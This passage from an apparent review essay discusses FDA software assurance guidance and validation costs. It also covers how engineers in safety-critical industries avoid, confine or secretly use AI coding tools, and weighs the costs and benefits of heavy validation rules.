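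In a webinar on its draft guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2022), the FDA quoted the old rule, which required manufacturers to validate this kind of software for its intended use "according to an established protocol", validate every change before approving it, and document the work. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies planned the same activities and paperwork regardless of a program's size, complexity or risk. Tests typically followed a script that listed each step and its expected result.

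The consultant Matlis reproduces cost estimates from slides that Cisco Vicenty, an FDA programme manager, presented at an industry event in 2018.

| Work | Old approach | Lighter approach |
|---|---|---|
| One analytics report | 43 hours, $3,870 | 10.5 hours, $945 |
| Assessing a software supplier | About 2,000 hours, $200,000 | About 400 hours, $40,000 |
| One test script | 14 hours | 2 hours |

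The slides also state that the cost of reports "drives reduced use of analytics". This is plausible, because an engineer who wants a report on why a moulding machine keeps drifting would first have to persuade someone to spend $3,870 on it.

Validation costs seem less likely to have stopped large companies from automating a factory. According to the same slides, lighter testing would save a $10 billion company with 100 systems an estimated $1.62 million a year, or about 0.016 percent of $10 billion. If the burden deterred people, it probably deterred them mainly from small uses, each of which had to cover the cost of its own paperwork.

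### Did the burden deter anyone?

Commentators make the claim more firmly than the FDA's guidance does. LIMSforum's *Computer Software Assurance (CSA)* reports that the FDA's Case for Quality programme found that the burden of validation was deterring investment in technology. Matlis wrote in MedTech Intelligence that the FDA recognised validation as a barrier.

The guidance now in force, FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), gives milder reasons. Manufacturers had asked for clearer expectations and for a way to validate software in shorter, repeated cycles. The FDA believes its recommendations will focus effort where it matters and help foster the use of new technology. The guidance's background section doesn't say that the old burden had kept manufacturers from adopting automation. The public evidence that it deterred them therefore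 comes mostly from one set of slides and second-hand accounts of what the FDA found.

The rule may never have required so much work. The FDA had encouraged a risk-based approach in its 2002 general guidance on software validation. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Understanding FDA’s CSA Guidance in the Context of Current Regulations and GAMP®* quotes Vicenty as saying that the new guidance would add nothing outside existing regulations and was a "matter of clarifying misperceptions".

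If he was right, companies had spent years overestimating what inspectors wanted. They had reason to, because an inspector may well cite a company for a missing record but is unlikely to complain about an unnecessary one. The quality manager who signs the file also doesn't lose out when a report is never commissioned.

People at the 2022 webinar were still wary. One asked whether testing without a script would conflict with the requirement for an "established protocol", and whether the FDA would change the regulation. The moderator relayed another question about how the agency would train its investigators. FDA staff answered that there was a lot of flexibility in what counted as a protocol. They also said they intended to train investigators once the guidance was final, but the agency did not issue the final version for nearly three more years.

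### How the FDA's approach works

Under the new guidance, a manufacturer first identifies what each function of a program is for. It then considers how the function could foreseeably fail, and whether the failure could make a device unsafe. If so, the function has "high process risk" and needs evidence in proportion to the harm the device could do. Otherwise, the manufacturer can do much less. For some low-risk functions, the supplier's testing may be enough.

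FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), the previous version of the guidance, gives two examples in which a human check changes the risk rating. In the first, a program orders materials and has them delivered to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate because a mix-up would be a nuisance. In the second, the ordering function is the same, but the risk is high because the program also does the checking and no person checks the materials before use.

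Aviation's rules on tools follow this logic and have the same weakness. The lower rating is justified only if the person really checks. After a year of correct deliveries, she may only glance at the labels, which raises the risk even though the software and its rating haven't changed.

The FDA also accepts unscripted testing, in which an experienced tester looks for faults without following written steps. The tester must still record what she tested, what went wrong and whether the software is acceptable, along with her name and the date. Manufacturers can use the system's own logs instead of screenshots.

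Based on the 2018 figures, a company could run seven unscripted tests in the time one scripted test used to take. It would find more faults overall if each unscripted test found more than a seventh as many as a scripted one. But testers can repeat a scripted test exactly after a change, and the FDA suggests considering scripted tests for high-risk functions.

The guidance is not binding, and it covers AI tools when manufacturers use them in production or quality systems. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the FDA had added examples and definitions to the final version but had not addressed some concerns about validating certain kinds of software and tools. The February 2026 reissue aligned the text with a new quality regulation, according to Medmarc's *FDA’s Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management*. The savings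 in the 2018 slides are forecasts made seven years before the final guidance, so they don't show what companies have gained from it.

### Leaving a tool unused

Engineers who face a burdensome rule can avoid a tool, use it only where they claim no certification credit for it, or use it without telling anyone.

The interviews include several cases of engineers not using AI tools for some of their work. One company in the 12-company study used agents to find product information but avoided AI-written embedded code. Another tried code-review agents but did not make them part of its workflow. Rules were only one cause, and lighter rules would not have removed two other obstacles. The first company said the code was hard to review and debug, and elsewhere confidentiality kept engineers from sending their data to the most capable models.

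### Using it without credit

The best-supported response is to confine tools to limited tasks. In the four companies that did this with agents, people could audit the output, and it went through reviews, tests or other safeguards before the next stage of work. Sun and Staron's experts would consider less human review only for low-risk work, such as documentation, test generation and builds that never reach customers. Test generation is an odd item on that list, given the AI-written test in Seres's example. The AUMOVIO developers in *Generation and Verification* similarly used their checker in addition to normal reviews.

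None of this breaks any rule, and in aviation it is what the rule-writers intended. But engineers who confine AI this way miss most of the time savings it could offer.

### Using it without saying so

Black Duck, a company that sells software security products, commissioned a survey of 785 development and security professionals about embedded software, which runs inside cars, machines and other equipment (Black Duck, 2025). The company reported that a quarter of the organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, and that 75 percent of those organisations admitted their developers were using them anyway. That is about 19 percent of the whole sample.

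In the same survey, about 89 percent of organisations reported that their teams used AI coding assistants. Added to the 25 percent that prohibit them, this makes 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of organisations must both prohibit the assistants and use them.

The survey shows that some engineers use AI even though their companies ban it. It doesn't show that safety rules cause this, because a company may ban AI to protect its source code or avoid licensing disputes, and much embedded software isn't safety-critical. The survey also misses any use the respondents didn't know about.

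The evidence from closer to regulated work is only anecdotal. An engineering lead at a bank told Bosch and colleagues that people were copying AI-generated material into their work with no record of where it came from. LHP, a consultancy that advises engineering companies, says AI-assisted work is ending up in safety cases before anyone involved knows it is there. A design owner at a renewable energy company advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". He could have been recommending concealment, or he could equally have meant that a contained and tested component should be judged on its evidence, whatever is inside it.

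Using the tool secretly is the worst of the three responses for calibrated trust. Reviewers will assume a colleague wrote the code and look for the mistakes a colleague would make. The company also can't learn how often the tool is wrong, because officially nobody is using it. A company that allowed the tool for drafts and required a label on them would have less formal control but would know more about what its engineers were relying on.

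### Are heavy rules worth their cost?

Supporters of heavy rules argue that people will rely on a new tool before anyone knows how it fails, unless something stops them. An engineering consultant gave Bosch and colleagues the example of engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop. It was in a controlled environment, the kind of precaution that heavy rules require.

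Rules can also protect the time engineers need to think. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites companies that promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent with AI-powered safety analysis. The paper raises the question of whether managers who have seen AI draft an analysis in minutes will still give engineers time to consider unusual cases. A manager can shorten a task that is merely good practice much more easily than one that a certification authority expects to see.

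Critics can answer that while a team waits for a tool's approval, it keeps relying on human reviewers, who also miss faults. If the company has never measured how often they do, it is asking for evidence about the tool that it doesn't have for its reviewers.

Some companies have measured how many defects their inspections miss. In the avionics projects that Nichols analysed, inspection by colleagues missed 32 percent of the defects present. Suppose a company introduces 100 defects a year and its inspections miss the same share. If a tool that would replace inspection misses 10 percent, each year of delay lets through 22 extra defects. If the tool misses 50 percent, each year of early use lets through 18 more than inspection would have. A company that knows neither rate can't tell whether it is delaying a better tool or approving a worse one, so the critics' argument supports measuring both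 rates.

The company's third choice is to run the tool as well as the inspection. If the two miss faults independently, about three faults would get through with the better tool and 16 with the worse one, both better than inspection alone. Aviation's rules permit this. Heavy rules do the most damage when they prevent it, as a blanket ban does, or make it expensive, as when companies put a minor report through the same validation as a machine that decides which parts are safe.

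Bosch and colleagues generalize this point as a hypothesis for others to test. They suggest that a company runs serious risks if it gives AI more authority than its safeguards can support, and suffers "unnecessary friction" if its safeguards are stricter than the AI's authority requires. Their closest example of friction is the bank, which requires a human in the loop for every AI system even though AI there only assists people. Its engineering lead acknowledged the friction and said the bank deliberately accepted it to lower risk.

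The amount of paperwork a rule requires is also a poor guide to how much evidence it produces. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) describes a persistent weakness in safety-critical engineering: people often reconstruct the reasons for a design when a certification review is due, instead of recording them when they make the decision. If the valve function's author waits until an audit is due to write down why she chose the half-second limit, her explanation may be tidy but wrong, and requiring a longer one won't make it more accurate.
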